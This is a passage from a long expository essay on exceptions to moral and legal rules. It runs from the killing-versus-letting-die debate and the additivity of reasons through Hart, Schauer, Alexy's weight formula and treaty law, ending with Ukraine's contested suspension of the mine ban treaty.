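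A small model shows how Rachels and Woollard could both be right about their cases. Suppose an act's wrongness is the harm involved minus the good achieved, and the act is wrong if the result is above zero. Suppose also that the good counts in full when you let someone die but only a tenth as much when you kill. Each death counts as 10 units of harm, and saving two people counts as 20 units of good.

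| Case | Harm | Good achieved | Letting die | Killing | Difference made by killing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cousin in the bath | 10 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 |
| Charlie on the hillside | 10 | 20 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 18 |

Killing makes no difference in the bathroom, because neither man achieves any good and a tenth of zero is zero. On the hillside, it makes an otherwise permissible act wrong. Someone who assumed that killing adds a fixed amount would calculate that amount as 0 from the bathroom pair and 18 from the hillside pair. This is an interaction, meaning that one factor's effect depends on which other factors are present. It is also an instance of the holism of reasons that Dancy defends.

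The model fits a point that Woollard takes from Warren Quinn. People who think the distinction between killing and letting die matters claim that killing is harder to justify. They don't have to claim that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified failure to save. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so their cases don't test whether killing is harder to justify.

In this model, whether active euthanasia is wrong depends on whether death harms the patient. Suppose a patient's death counts as 10 units of harm and the relief of his pain as 15 units of good. Letting him die then scores −5, which makes it permissible, and a lethal injection scores 8.5, which makes it wrong. A supporter of the American Medical Association's statement could accept this and still agree with Rachels about Smith and Jones. If death is no harm to this patient, as Rachels argues, both acts score below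 zero and are permissible. The patient's consent might also remove the discount on the good that killing achieves, which would be another interaction. Woollard concludes that active and passive euthanasia differ morally, but that it doesn't follow that active euthanasia is impermissible.

Kagan also doubts that our reactions are precise enough for this method. Rachels's argument depends on our noticing any moral difference between the two men, however small, while we are reacting to their willingness to drown a child for money. Richard Trammell compares this to tasting two wines after mixing both with the juice of green persimmons, a very astringent fruit. We could not tell the wines apart, but they might still differ.

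### Is there only one difference?

Even the first step, finding two cases that differ in only one respect, is disputed, because turning a case of letting die into a case of killing tends to change something else too. Scott Hill sets a rival pair of cases in the same bathroom, and in both Jones finds his cousin face down in the water. In one, Jones watches the child die, and in the other he insists on killing the child rather than letting him drown. Hill thinks the killing is worse.

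Zak Kopeikin replies that we may be reacting to the killer's preference instead of his act, so he describes two men with the same preferences. Smith and Jones each find a young cousin unconscious and drowning. Neither man cares whether the child dies by his hand, and each tosses a coin to decide. Smith gets heads and holds the child under, while Jones gets tails and watches. The two men seem equally bad in this case.

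Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, also sees no difference in the coin cases, but he doesn't trust this reaction because the coin draws attention to luck. He compares the case with two drunk drivers who hit the same kerb, one of whom kills a family on the pavement. At first that driver seems to have done something worse, but the two acts begin to seem the same when we focus on how only luck separates the drivers. If attention to luck makes different acts look alike, we would see no difference in the coin cases whether or not killing is worse, so they can't test whether it is.

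Hill also offers pairs of cases without violence. In one, Jones either lets a gas leak kill his cousin or repairs the leak and then releases gas of his own. In another, you spend $3,400 over four years on things like video games, fancy beer, dental work and books for your children, when the money could have saved a child's life. Alternatively, you get the same goods in exchange for pressing buttons that cause a child to die. Hill thinks the spending is permissible and the button-pressing is not.

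Hill's criticism of the coin cases is convincing, but his own pairs have a related weakness. The Jones who insists on killing has a desire that the Jones who watches lacks. Hill replies that this desire would be no worse unless killing were worse, just as insisting on wearing a green shirt during a murder makes the murder no worse. But the desire might be worse for another reason, such as the hostility it shows toward the child. The spending pair also has an extra difference, since many other people could have paid to save the child you failed to help.

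Hill suggests a looser definition. Two cases can count as a pair if they are as similar as possible given that one is a killing and the other is not, or if all their other differences result from that difference. This makes suitable pairs easier to find, but we may then be judging something that accompanies killing rather than killing itself.

### Can moral factors still add up?

A defender of Rachels can reply that moral factors do add up once we identify the right ones. Keeling (2021) reports in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that Roger Crisp regards finding such factors as the aim of moral theory.

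An example in Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows how this could work. On a view inspired by Kant, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy than happy. Brown gives the four combinations these illustrative values:

| Person | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Virtuous and happy | 6 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 |
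| Vicious and happy | 0 |

Happiness adds 2 if the person is virtuous and subtracts 2 if the person is vicious, so it has no fixed value. We can replace the factor "is happy" with "gets what she deserves". If virtue is worth 4 and getting what one deserves is worth 2, addition then gives the values of all four cases. The interaction between virtue and happiness remains, but it is now part of the definition of "gets what she deserves".

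Brown proves more generally that, whatever values we assign to complete situations, we can find values for their parts that add up to them, as long as we count nothing twice. He calls additivity "naive" if it says that the value of "A and B" is always the value of A plus the value of B. If B is the same as A, this makes the value of A equal to twice itself, so everything is worth zero. In Brown's corrected version, we add to the value of A only the value of the part of "A and B" that A does not already contain, which is the statement "not A, or B".

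In the Kantian example, the smallest parts are statements that rule out a single combination. The matching values are as follows.

| Statement | Value |
| --- | --- |
| She is not both virtuous and happy | −2 |
| She is not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| She is not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| She is not both vicious and happy | 4 |

The last three statements are true of a virtuous and happy person, and their values add up to 6.

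Brown concludes that Kagan has exposed only a naive additive fallacy. This saves additivity but doesn't help Rachels. Under corrected additivity, happiness can improve one situation and spoil another, so killing can also matter on the hillside and not in the bathroom. To extend his conclusion from Smith and Jones to the hospital, Rachels needs the further premise that killing is one of the factors with a fixed value, which his pair of cases can't establish.

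Keeling argues that we can't always decide what to do by adding up reasons. In the additive model he considers, each factor counts as +1 if present and −1 if absent. We multiply each by its weight, add the results and act if the total is high enough. He compares two everyday decisions. In the first, you want a plant that needs little water and flowers in summer, and you should buy one only if it has both features. In the second, you need baked beans and a purple scarf, and you should go into a shop if it sells either. If all the weights are 1, the total is 2 when both factors are present, 0 when one is and −2 when neither is. A total of 0 must therefore be too low to buy the plant but high enough to go into the shop. Keeling proves that no other choice of weights avoids this conflict.

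One way out is to add a constant to the total. Keeling objects that the constant corresponds to nothing we notice when we deliberate, and that we can't choose its size without already knowing the right answer. But in these examples, the price of the plant and the time it takes to go into the shop are obvious candidates. Suppose that absent features count as 0, the plant's price as −1.5 and the trouble of going into the shop as −0.5. Addition then gives the right answer in both cases. Keeling's proof assumes that such background considerations balance out, which is itself an other-things-equal assumption. His dilemma is therefore a weaker objection to additivity than it first appears, because a fuller list of reasons may often resolve it.

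Another of Keeling's examples is a stronger objection to the method of matched pairs. A bomb that would destroy all life on Earth goes off only if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in opposite positions. Both are now up. Two villains who don't know about each other plan to flip the switches at midnight, one in each city. If the Chicago villain fails to get past the guards, the London villain's success kills everyone. If the Chicago villain succeeds, the London villain's success saves everyone. Two perfectly matched comparisons therefore give opposite answers about whether the London villain's success is good or bad. A defender of additivity can correctly say that what ultimately matters is whether the bomb goes off. But the guard in London has to decide whether to stop a break-in, and she can't tell whether stopping it would help without knowing what is happening in Chicago.

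### What a matched pair can establish

A matched pair can refute a general claim. If Rachels is right about Smith and Jones, killing is not always worse than letting die, and if Woollard is right about the hillside, the difference sometimes matters. Both can be right, and their conclusions conflict only if we treat one pair as representative of all others.

Establishing a general claim takes much more than one pair of cases. Suppose five other yes-or-no factors could interact with killing, such as the agent's motive, the victim's consent, whether the act saves others, whether the victim would soon die anyway, and whether the agent is responsible for the victim's care. These give 2⁵ = 32 possible backgrounds, and each pair of cases tests only one of them.

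A theory of why killing matters would predict which backgrounds make a difference, so fewer would need testing. Woollard argues that, without such a theory, pairs of cases show at most that people treat the distinction between doing and allowing harm as important. She develops Quinn's idea that my body belongs to me only if I have a special say over what happens to it. Someone who kills me intrudes on what is mine, and a duty to rescue someone gives that person a claim on what is mine because of their need. On this view, both the prohibition on doing harm and the permission to allow some harms protect a person's say over her own body. The theory would identify what an exception to the rule against killing has to remove, as Väyrynen's "normative basis" does for lying.

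### Do people accept what a case stipulates?

The method also assumes that readers judge the case they are given. Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, tested this in seven studies with 968 participants. They found that people replace the outcomes stated in a dilemma with their own estimates of what would probably happen, even when told explicitly that an action will have a particular result. These estimates then affect their moral judgements.

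This matters for the two trolley cases, which philosophers and psychologists have used even more than Smith and Jones. In the switch case, you can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, but people are generally more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man.

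Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, ran two experiments with dilemmas similar to these. Participants judged the probabilities of the outcomes differently in the two dilemmas, and these judgements were associated with their choices. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (2020) found the same association. Its participants mostly gave probabilities below 100%, although the instructions said that the outcomes "will" happen. In personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, they were surer that the one person would die, and less sure that killing him would save the five, than in impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch case. For someone with these beliefs, the two cases differ in the probabilities of the outcomes as well as in the push.

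These correlations don't settle which comes first, because a person who finds the push repugnant may persuade himself that it wouldn't work. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (2022) provides stronger evidence from an experiment that varied plausibility directly. About 320 participants responded to dilemmas in which the proposed action was either plausible or implausible. Their responses were more utilitarian, meaning more favourable to sacrificing a few to save more, when the action was plausible (an average of 3.91 against 3.53, with standard deviations of about 1.2). The difference appeared when people chose what to do, but not when they judged the act. Plausibility accounted for only about 2% of the variation, so doubts about whether an action would work probably explain only part of the gap between the switch and the footbridge.

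People can also add facts that a description leaves out. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) studies this problem in political science, where researchers often change one detail of an imaginary scenario and compare the answers. Its main example extends an experiment by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks on whether people in democracies are less willing to attack another democracy. Respondents read about a country that is developing nuclear weapons, described to some as "a democracy" and to others as "not a democracy". Those who read "a democracy" may also infer that the country is in Europe. If they are then less willing to support an attack, the reason could be the country's location rather than its form of government.

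Dafoe and colleagues call the missing condition "information equivalence", which holds when the change in wording does not alter respondents' beliefs about the background of the scenario. Researchers can check this with a placebo test, which asks about something that the country's form of government could not have affected, such as the continent it is on. If the two groups give different answers, they were imagining countries that differed in more than their form of government. The team predicted that people would fill in missing details according to real-world correlations, and their four survey experiments supported this. They found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed.

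They also compared three remedies. Asking respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract did not work. Spelling out background details made beliefs about those details and closely related ones more equal, but not beliefs about other details. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance determines the feature of interest, such as one in which a coup narrowly succeeds or fails. This tended to make all background beliefs more equal, but it has other problems. For instance, a country that has just had a coup attempt is not typical.

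Rachels used the second of these remedies, spelling out details, when he gave Smith and Jones the same motive, plan and relationship to the child. Readers can still assume things he left out, for example that a man who has drowned a child is more likely to kill again than one who only stood ready to. Later research has taken both concerns further. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) applies information equivalence to research on how the costs of war affect public support for it. *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how moral judgements respond to the probability of success and to the ratio of lives saved to lives lost.

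### From a matched pair to a real choice

In Rachels's first hospital example, killing the patient and letting him die differ in several respects. The patient is dying of throat cancer, in pain that doctors can no longer relieve, and asks for an end to it. Whether his doctor stops treatment or gives a lethal injection affects how long he will live, how much he will suffer and what legal risk the doctor takes. Rachels's first argument against the American Medical Association's statement depends on one of these differences, because letting a patient die may prolong his suffering. The principle "other things being equal, let a patient die rather than kill him" therefore implies nothing about this patient, even if it is true.

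We could loosen the comparative reading so that a principle settles a choice whenever every other difference favours the same option. This helps little when the options differ in many respects. Suppose that two hospital policies differ in ten independent respects, such as cost, deaths and waiting times, and that each respect is equally likely to favour either policy. The chance that a given policy is better in all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the chance that either one is better in all ten is 1 in 512. With only three respects, it would be 1 in 4.

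Differences between actual cases are not independent. A well-funded policy may be better in several respects at once, which raises the chance that it is better in every respect. But hospitals usually drop policies that are worse in every respect before the final choice, so the remaining options tend to involve trade-offs. Changes that would each be an improvement alone may also not be an improvement together, because they can interact. Economists have shown this for markets in the theory of second best.

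A doctor can still use a matched pair to work out which facts to look for. If Rachels is right, the doctor should not assume that giving a lethal injection is worse than letting a patient die merely because it is a killing. But she has to find out how long her patient would take to die without treatment, whether any other drug could control his pain, and whether he would make the same request tomorrow.

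## How law writes exceptions and who must prove them

A judge usually has to decide a case on the evidence the parties bring to court, while a doctor can sometimes wait for more facts about her patient. Because one party has to lose even when facts are missing, legal systems have had to settle how much of an exception to write down and what happens when nobody can establish whether it applies.

### Rules that end in "unless"

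The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account in his 1949 essay *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*. He borrowed the word "defeasible" from property law, where someone can fully own an interest in land that will end if a certain event occurs. Hart thought many legal concepts work this way, and his main example was contract. A student of English law who has learned that a contract needs an offer, an acceptance and usually "consideration", something given in exchange for the promise, must still learn what can follow the word "unless" before he knows when a contract binds. Hart's list includes fraud, threats, insanity, an immoral purpose, and a fundamental change of circumstances, such as the outbreak of a war, that makes performance impossible.

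Legal theorists had tried to replace this list with a single positive condition, that the parties must give true, full and free consent. Hart thought they had it backwards, because judges ask whether the defendant has made out one of the defences, and "free consent" is a name for the cases in which he hasn't. Väyrynen assumes that all the exceptions to a hedged principle have one basis, whereas Hart saw a mixed collection that no single condition explains.

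Hart also claimed that saying "he did it" ascribes responsibility, as a legal charge does, rather than describing an event. Other philosophers attacked this, and by 1968 he had given up the essay's main claims, but he kept the point about rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a case much like Morty's and argues that a promise can bind us even though nobody can list every exception in advance. "A rule that ends with the word 'unless…' is still a rule," he wrote.

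Contract law shows why he was right. Each defence has its own conditions, and a defendant who dislikes the bargain must establish one of them or persuade a court to recognise a new defence by analogy.

*Defeasibility of Moral and Legal Norms* (Strahovnik 2018) describes a similar moral principle from Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. On their model, a killing is wrong if no other feature of the situation explains why its being a killing doesn't count against it, and if the reasons for it don't outweigh that reason against it. The first condition fails when a duty is cancelled, and the second when it is outweighed. Lawyers tend to distinguish the two. Threats make a contract voidable, so the victim can escape it entirely, while someone who damages a neighbour's dock to save his ship in a storm may have acted lawfully and still have to pay for the dock.

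Legal exceptions, like moral ones, can have exceptions of their own. Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, model a law on lending with five rules:

1. Nobody may engage in credit activities.
2. A person with a credit licence may.
3. An employee acting for a licensed employer may.
4. A banned person may not.
5. An insolvent person is banned.

Rules 2 and 3 take priority over rule 1, and rule 4 takes priority over both. A woman with a licence may therefore lend money, but not if she turns out to be insolvent. Di Florio and colleagues call a legal conclusion's explanation "stable" if no further facts could overturn it. The explanation "she has a licence, so she may lend" is unstable because her insolvency could still come to light. "She is insolvent, so she is banned, so she may not lend" is stable because none of the five rules overrides a ban.

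They also compare how hard the two tasks are for a computer. Applying such rules to known facts is quick even when there are many rules. Checking that no additional fact would change the answer is a co-NP-complete problem, and computer scientists generally expect that no method can solve such problems quickly in every case. So even when every exception is written down, it can be much easier to work out what follows from the known facts than to rule out an unknown fact that would change the conclusion.

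### Closed lists and open clauses

Drafters can write a closed list of exceptions or an open clause. A European Union copyright directive of 2001 uses a closed list. It gives authors and record producers exclusive rights over copying, and member states may allow only the exceptions it lists, such as quotation, parody and teaching. In *Pelham* (2019), the European Court of Justice considered a German hip-hop track that repeated about two seconds of a recording by the band Kraftwerk. German law had a general exception for "free use", which wasn't on the European list, and the court held that member states could not add exceptions of their own.

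The United States Copyright Act permits "fair use". Courts must consider factors that include the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. The word "include" allows them to consider other factors too. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a rap group's commercial parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use, although the statute doesn't mention parody.

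A closed list of copyright exceptions tells people in advance which uses are allowed, but it goes out of date. Researchers who wanted to analyse large collections of text by computer had to wait until a 2019 European directive for a general exception, while American courts could deal with similar copying case by case. But an American user may learn whether a use was fair only after an expensive lawsuit. The difference between the two approaches is also smaller than it looks, because European judges can't invent exceptions but still have to decide what counts as a quotation or a parody.

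### When nobody can find out

The burden of proof determines who loses if it cannot be established whether an exception applies. An English case, *Joseph Constantine Steamship Line v Imperial Smelting Corporation* (1942), shows how much can depend on it. A company had chartered the steamship *Kingswood* to carry a cargo from Australia. Before the ship could load, a boiler exploded, and the delay was so long that it defeated the purpose of the contract. The charterers sued, and the shipowners replied that the explosion had ended the contract, a defence English law calls "frustration". This defence isn't available to a party whose own fault caused the event.

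Nobody ever found out why the boiler exploded, so the owners' liability depended on which side had the burden of proof. The Court of Appeal thought the owners had to prove they were not at fault, and ruled for the charterers because the owners couldn't. On the same evidence, the House of Lords ruled for the owners because it thought the charterers had to prove fault and had failed to do so.

Deciding who must prove an exception means choosing which mistakes to accept, and legal systems choose differently for the same exception. In England, once a defendant accused of murder has raised some evidence of self-defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Until 2019, Ohio required the defendant to prove self-defence on the balance of probabilities, a rule the US Supreme Court allowed in *Martin v. Ohio* (1987). If a jury thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant was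 defending herself, she goes free in England but would have gone to prison under Ohio's old rule.

Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, give a formal counterpart, using rules of the form "if B is proved, conclude D, so long as the exception is not provable". Their example, from Plato's *Republic*, is the norm that one ought to return what one has borrowed, which fails if the lender of a weapon has since gone mad. On the no-defeater reading, the borrower's duty depends on whether the lender is mad, whereas in this logic the conclusion that he ought to return the weapon depends on whether the madness can be proved. If the lender hides his madness so well that it cannot be proved, a borrower who applies the rule correctly will wrongly conclude that he ought to return the weapon.

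They think that someone reasoning with norms has to accept this risk, because a more sceptical policy would reject too many genuine obligations. Courts accept it for a similar reason, and also because they have to decide cases. In the *Kingswood* case, the House of Lords decided who should bear the loss if it remained unknown whether the ship's owners had been careful. When the possible loss is a mass poisoning rather than a shipping bill, who bears the burden of proof may matter more than anything else in the rule.

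### Does every legal rule have an unwritten "unless"?

Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, denied that defeasibility is essential to law. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he discusses a restaurant that bans dogs because they tend to annoy the customers. The ban excludes well-behaved dogs but allows noisy children. If the waiter could admit any dog that seemed unlikely to annoy anyone, he would be applying the owner's purpose directly, and the ban would not affect his decision. Schauer argues that rules are useful because people don't reconsider them whenever they give a poor result. Following a rule saves people time, lets others predict what they will do, and keeps decisions away from people whose judgement the rule-maker doesn't trust.

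He applied this to Hart's claim in essays published in 1998 and 2012. Hart was right that legislators can't foresee every case. But when an unforeseen case arises, a legal system can either let the judge add an exception or require her to apply the rule and accept the bad result. Which it does depends on the system, so defeasibility is a feature of how officials treat rules, not of rules as such.

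American courts have sometimes read an unwritten exception into a statute and sometimes refused to. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a federal statute required holders of mining claims to file papers each year "prior to December 31". The Locke family filed on December 31. Congress had almost certainly meant "by the end of the year", but the Supreme Court held that the family had missed the deadline and lost their claims.

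Schauer's critics think that cases like *Riggs* reflect more than the habits of particular legal systems. Neil MacCormick argued in 1995 that legislators state the ordinarily necessary and presumptively sufficient conditions for a legal right, and rely on courts to supply the rest from other legal principles. Strahovnik lists Richard Tur's *Defeasibilism* (2001) among the works that extend legal defeasibility to norms in general. A critic can also point out that almost every legal system gives somebody the power to prevent an intolerable result. If judges can't, prosecutors can decline to bring charges, and a head of state can pardon.

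This seems true, but it doesn't refute Schauer, who can reply that a pardon leaves the rule unchanged. He also accepted that officials may set a rule aside for especially strong reasons, a view he called "presumptive positivism". The remaining disagreement is mostly about how strong the reasons must be and who may judge them. Schauer's arguments are strongest when the rule is roughly right and there are many small cases, and weaker when a single application could do enormous damage. But that is also when the person asking for an exception is most likely to be frightened, hurried or self-interested.

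### Weighing by formula

Constitutional courts in many countries take a different approach from either *Riggs* or *Locke*. They treat rights as principles that can conflict, and they weigh them in each case. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to show that this weighing has a rational structure, and he expressed it as a "weight formula":

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

On each side, I is how seriously a decision for the other side would interfere with the principle, A is the principle's abstract weight, and R is the reliability of the evidence for the interference. Alexy gives a light interference the value 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4. Evidence scores 1 if it is reliable, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. The first principle prevails if W is above 1, and the second if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the two are tied, and Alexy holds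 that the court should leave the matter to the legislature.

Suppose a legislature orders a factory to close because its smoke may cause serious illness in the neighbourhood. The closure is certain to interfere seriously with the owner's freedom to run her business. The two principles, protecting health and protecting the freedom to run a business, each have an abstract weight of 1.

| Evidence that the smoke causes illness | Owner's side | Neighbours' side | W | Result |
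| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 1 | Tie, so the closure stands |
| Plausible | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 × ½ = 2 | 2 | The owner wins |
| Not evidently false | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 × ¼ = 1 | 4 | The owner wins |

Halving the reliability of the evidence about the smoke reverses the court's decision, although the illness would be just as bad. The reversal here depends on the rule for ties. Every value on Alexy's scale is a power of two, so a single halving can change the outcome only by moving W from 1, which is a tie, to 2, or from ½ to 1. If the court gives health an abstract weight of 1.5, the decision reverses without a tie. W is then 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67, with reliable evidence and 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33, with plausible evidence.

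Critics often object that the numbers rest on hidden judgements. Nothing measures whether closing a factory is a "moderate" or a "serious" interference, yet moving it by one step changes W as much as halving the evidence. Jürgen Habermas had already argued that courts have no rational standards for weighing and so do it arbitrarily or by habit. Alexy replied that people can give reasons for calling an interference light or serious. For example, most people would agree that making tobacco companies print health warnings interferes only lightly with their business, while the health risks of smoking are serious. He treated the numbers as judgements rather than measurements, and the formula shows which judgements a court has to defend.

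That defence is fair but limited, because the formula also makes a questionable assumption about how the factors combine. Since the values are powers of two, multiplying them is the same as adding 0, 1 or 2 points for the seriousness of the interference and 0, −1 or −2 points for the evidence. Each factor then contributes a fixed number of points whatever the others are, an assumption that Kagan criticised in arguments about killing and letting die.

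The scale also stops at 4, so smoke that might poison a street and smoke that might poison a continent both count as "serious". If the evidence for either harm is only "not evidently false", any certain interference of moderate weight outweighs it. Alexy allowed for finer scales, but someone still has to set the maximum and the spacing between steps.

### Changed circumstances between states

States that want to escape a treaty have long argued that circumstances have changed. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies most of the rules on treaties, allows this argument in Article 62 under narrow conditions. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen by the parties. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent to the treaty, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform. A state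 can't use the argument against a treaty that establishes a boundary, or if the change results from its own breach. That last condition resembles the one that mattered for the *Kingswood*. A state that satisfies all the conditions may end the treaty, withdraw from it or suspend it.

The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing dangers to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water, and in 1992 it declared the treaty terminated. Czechoslovakia went ahead with its own scheme, which diverted most of the river.

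Hungary argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally because communism had collapsed in both countries, the project had become less profitable, and scientists knew more about its environmental effects. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that the political system of 1977 was not linked closely enough to the treaty's purpose to be an essential basis of consent, and that lower profits did not radically transform the obligations. It also found that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had articles that let the parties take it into account. Under Article 62, a state may *not* invoke a change "unless" the conditions hold, and the judges took this wording to mean that the argument should succeed only in exceptional cases.

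Hungary had also pleaded necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation. The court said that the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, that it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and that the state pleading necessity must not have helped cause the situation. The court accepted that the environment was an essential interest. But it found that Hungary had not shown that such a peril existed in 1989, that it had other ways to protect the river and the water supply, and that it had helped cause the situation by first asking to slow the works down and then to speed them up.

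Two of the court's holdings matter for dangers that nobody fully understands. The court held that serious uncertainty about the dams' effects could not by itself prove that a peril existed, so the scientific doubt counted against the state that relied on it. It also held that the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met.

The court also explained that a fundamental change can end a treaty, whereas necessity leaves it in existence but perhaps dormant. The duty to comply revives as soon as the necessity ends, and Hungary itself accepted that it might owe compensation in the meantime. Necessity therefore outweighs the obligation without cancelling it, as can happen with a promise.

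States have almost never succeeded in invoking Article 62. The closest case may be *Racke* (1998), in which the European Court of Justice upheld the European Community's decision to suspend a trade agreement with Yugoslavia as the country broke up in war. But the court asked only whether the Community had made an obvious mistake. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at Geneva, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change since the Vienna Convention came into force.

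### Ukraine and the mine ban treaty

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, the mine ban treaty that Kolb discusses, commits its members "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. It allows no reservations. Many arms control treaties let a member leave when it decides that its supreme interests are in danger. A member of the Ottawa Convention may also withdraw, with six months' notice and a full explanation, but if it is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months are up, Article 20 delays the withdrawal until the conflict ends.

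Ukraine ratified the Ottawa Treaty in 2005, and Russia never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Russian forces used at least thirteen types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal, citing the threat from Russia. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect in February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). These countries could leave because they were not at war, but Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was under attack.

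Ukraine chose to suspend the Ottawa Convention instead. Parliament passed a law by 299 votes, with 334 members present, and the government notified the United Nations in July 2025. The notice, which the United Nations circulated as *Ukraine* (2025), is a single sentence that refers only to the Vienna Convention in general. *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, sets out the reasons. It is by Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, lawyers in Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity. The government's explanatory note to the law invoked the failure of the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had promised in 1994 not to use force against Ukraine. It also cited an alleged Russian intention to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. Ukraine preferred suspension to withdrawal, the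 note explained, because it shared the treaty's aims and meant to comply again once the threat was over.

Zavorotko and Plotnikov concede that the outbreak of a war can't be enough on its own, since the treaty was made for wars. Something "much more fundamental" is needed, and they think the collapse of Ukraine's security guarantees and an attempt to destroy the nation are at least serious candidates.

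Critics reply that Ukraine can't invoke Article 62. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, 2025) relies on Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which deals with the outbreak of hostilities. It quotes a leading commentary saying that hostilities would otherwise be an excellent example of a fundamental change, but that they fall outside the convention because of Article 73. This is a good answer to Ukraine's notice, which cites only the Vienna Convention. But it is incomplete, because Article 73 leaves the effects of war on treaties to other rules of international law, and Ukraine could try to rely on those.

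Another argument is that a state allowed to withdraw under the exit clause can presumably also take the milder step of suspending. But Kolb argues that suspension would then have to meet the conditions for withdrawal, which would delay the effect of Ukraine's suspension until the end of the war, when it would no longer be useful.

If Article 62 does apply, Ukraine has to show that the change was unforeseen. According to RBC-Ukraine, Ukraine's foreign ministry stressed that the present circumstances "could not have been foreseen" when the country signed and ratified. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic answer that Ukraine could have foreseen some armed conflict, even if not this one. Kolb thinks the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have, and that this has to be proved. There may be evidence that they did. According to *What use is a mine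 ban treaty*, a Responsible Statecraft article that opposes the suspension, the negotiators in 1997 rejected a proposal to allow suspension during conflicts with states outside the treaty. If so, they had considered almost exactly Ukraine's position and decided that the ban should still hold.

It is also unclear whether the war transformed Ukraine's obligations. Duncan Hollis, a law professor at Temple University, observes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025) that the treaty doesn't make a member's duties depend on whether its enemy has joined. The duty not to lay mines is the same as it was in 2006, when the treaty entered into force for Ukraine, but obeying it has become a greater burden. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a greater burden was not enough. A defender of Ukraine can reply that Hungary stood to lose money and Ukraine may lose its independence, but Article 62 refers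 to the extent of the obligations, not the burden of keeping them.

Ukraine's remaining legal routes look worse. It can't claim that Russia breached the treaty, because Russia never joined it. Hollis also rules out necessity, because a state can't plead necessity against an obligation that excludes it, and the words "never under any circumstances" appear to do that. Even a valid claim under Article 62 would not take effect at once, since the Vienna Convention requires a state to notify the other parties and deal with their objections first.

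Switzerland, Austria, Belgium, Norway and several other members sent objections to the United Nations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) called the suspension incompatible with international law. At their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025, the members rejected suspension in their final report, which Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* quotes: "The Convention does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations."

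This is strong evidence of how the members understand their treaty, but it isn't a judgment. Zavorotko and Plotnikov point out that the meeting has no power to rule on violations and that no other forum seems to exist. A senior United Nations official had already told the members to settle the dispute among themselves. A burden of proof normally decides a case like this when the facts are unclear, but only if there is a court to apply it. Without one, Ukraine and the objecting states can each keep acting on their own view.

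That was still the position in early December 2026. The treaty's 162 members count Ukraine among them, while Ukraine maintains that it has suspended its obligations. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) reported indications from multiple sources that Ukrainian forces have used antipersonnel mines since 2024, though the scale is unclear, and that people in Ukraine are making them. Ukraine had not submitted its annual report under the treaty, so the other members had no current account of its stockpile.

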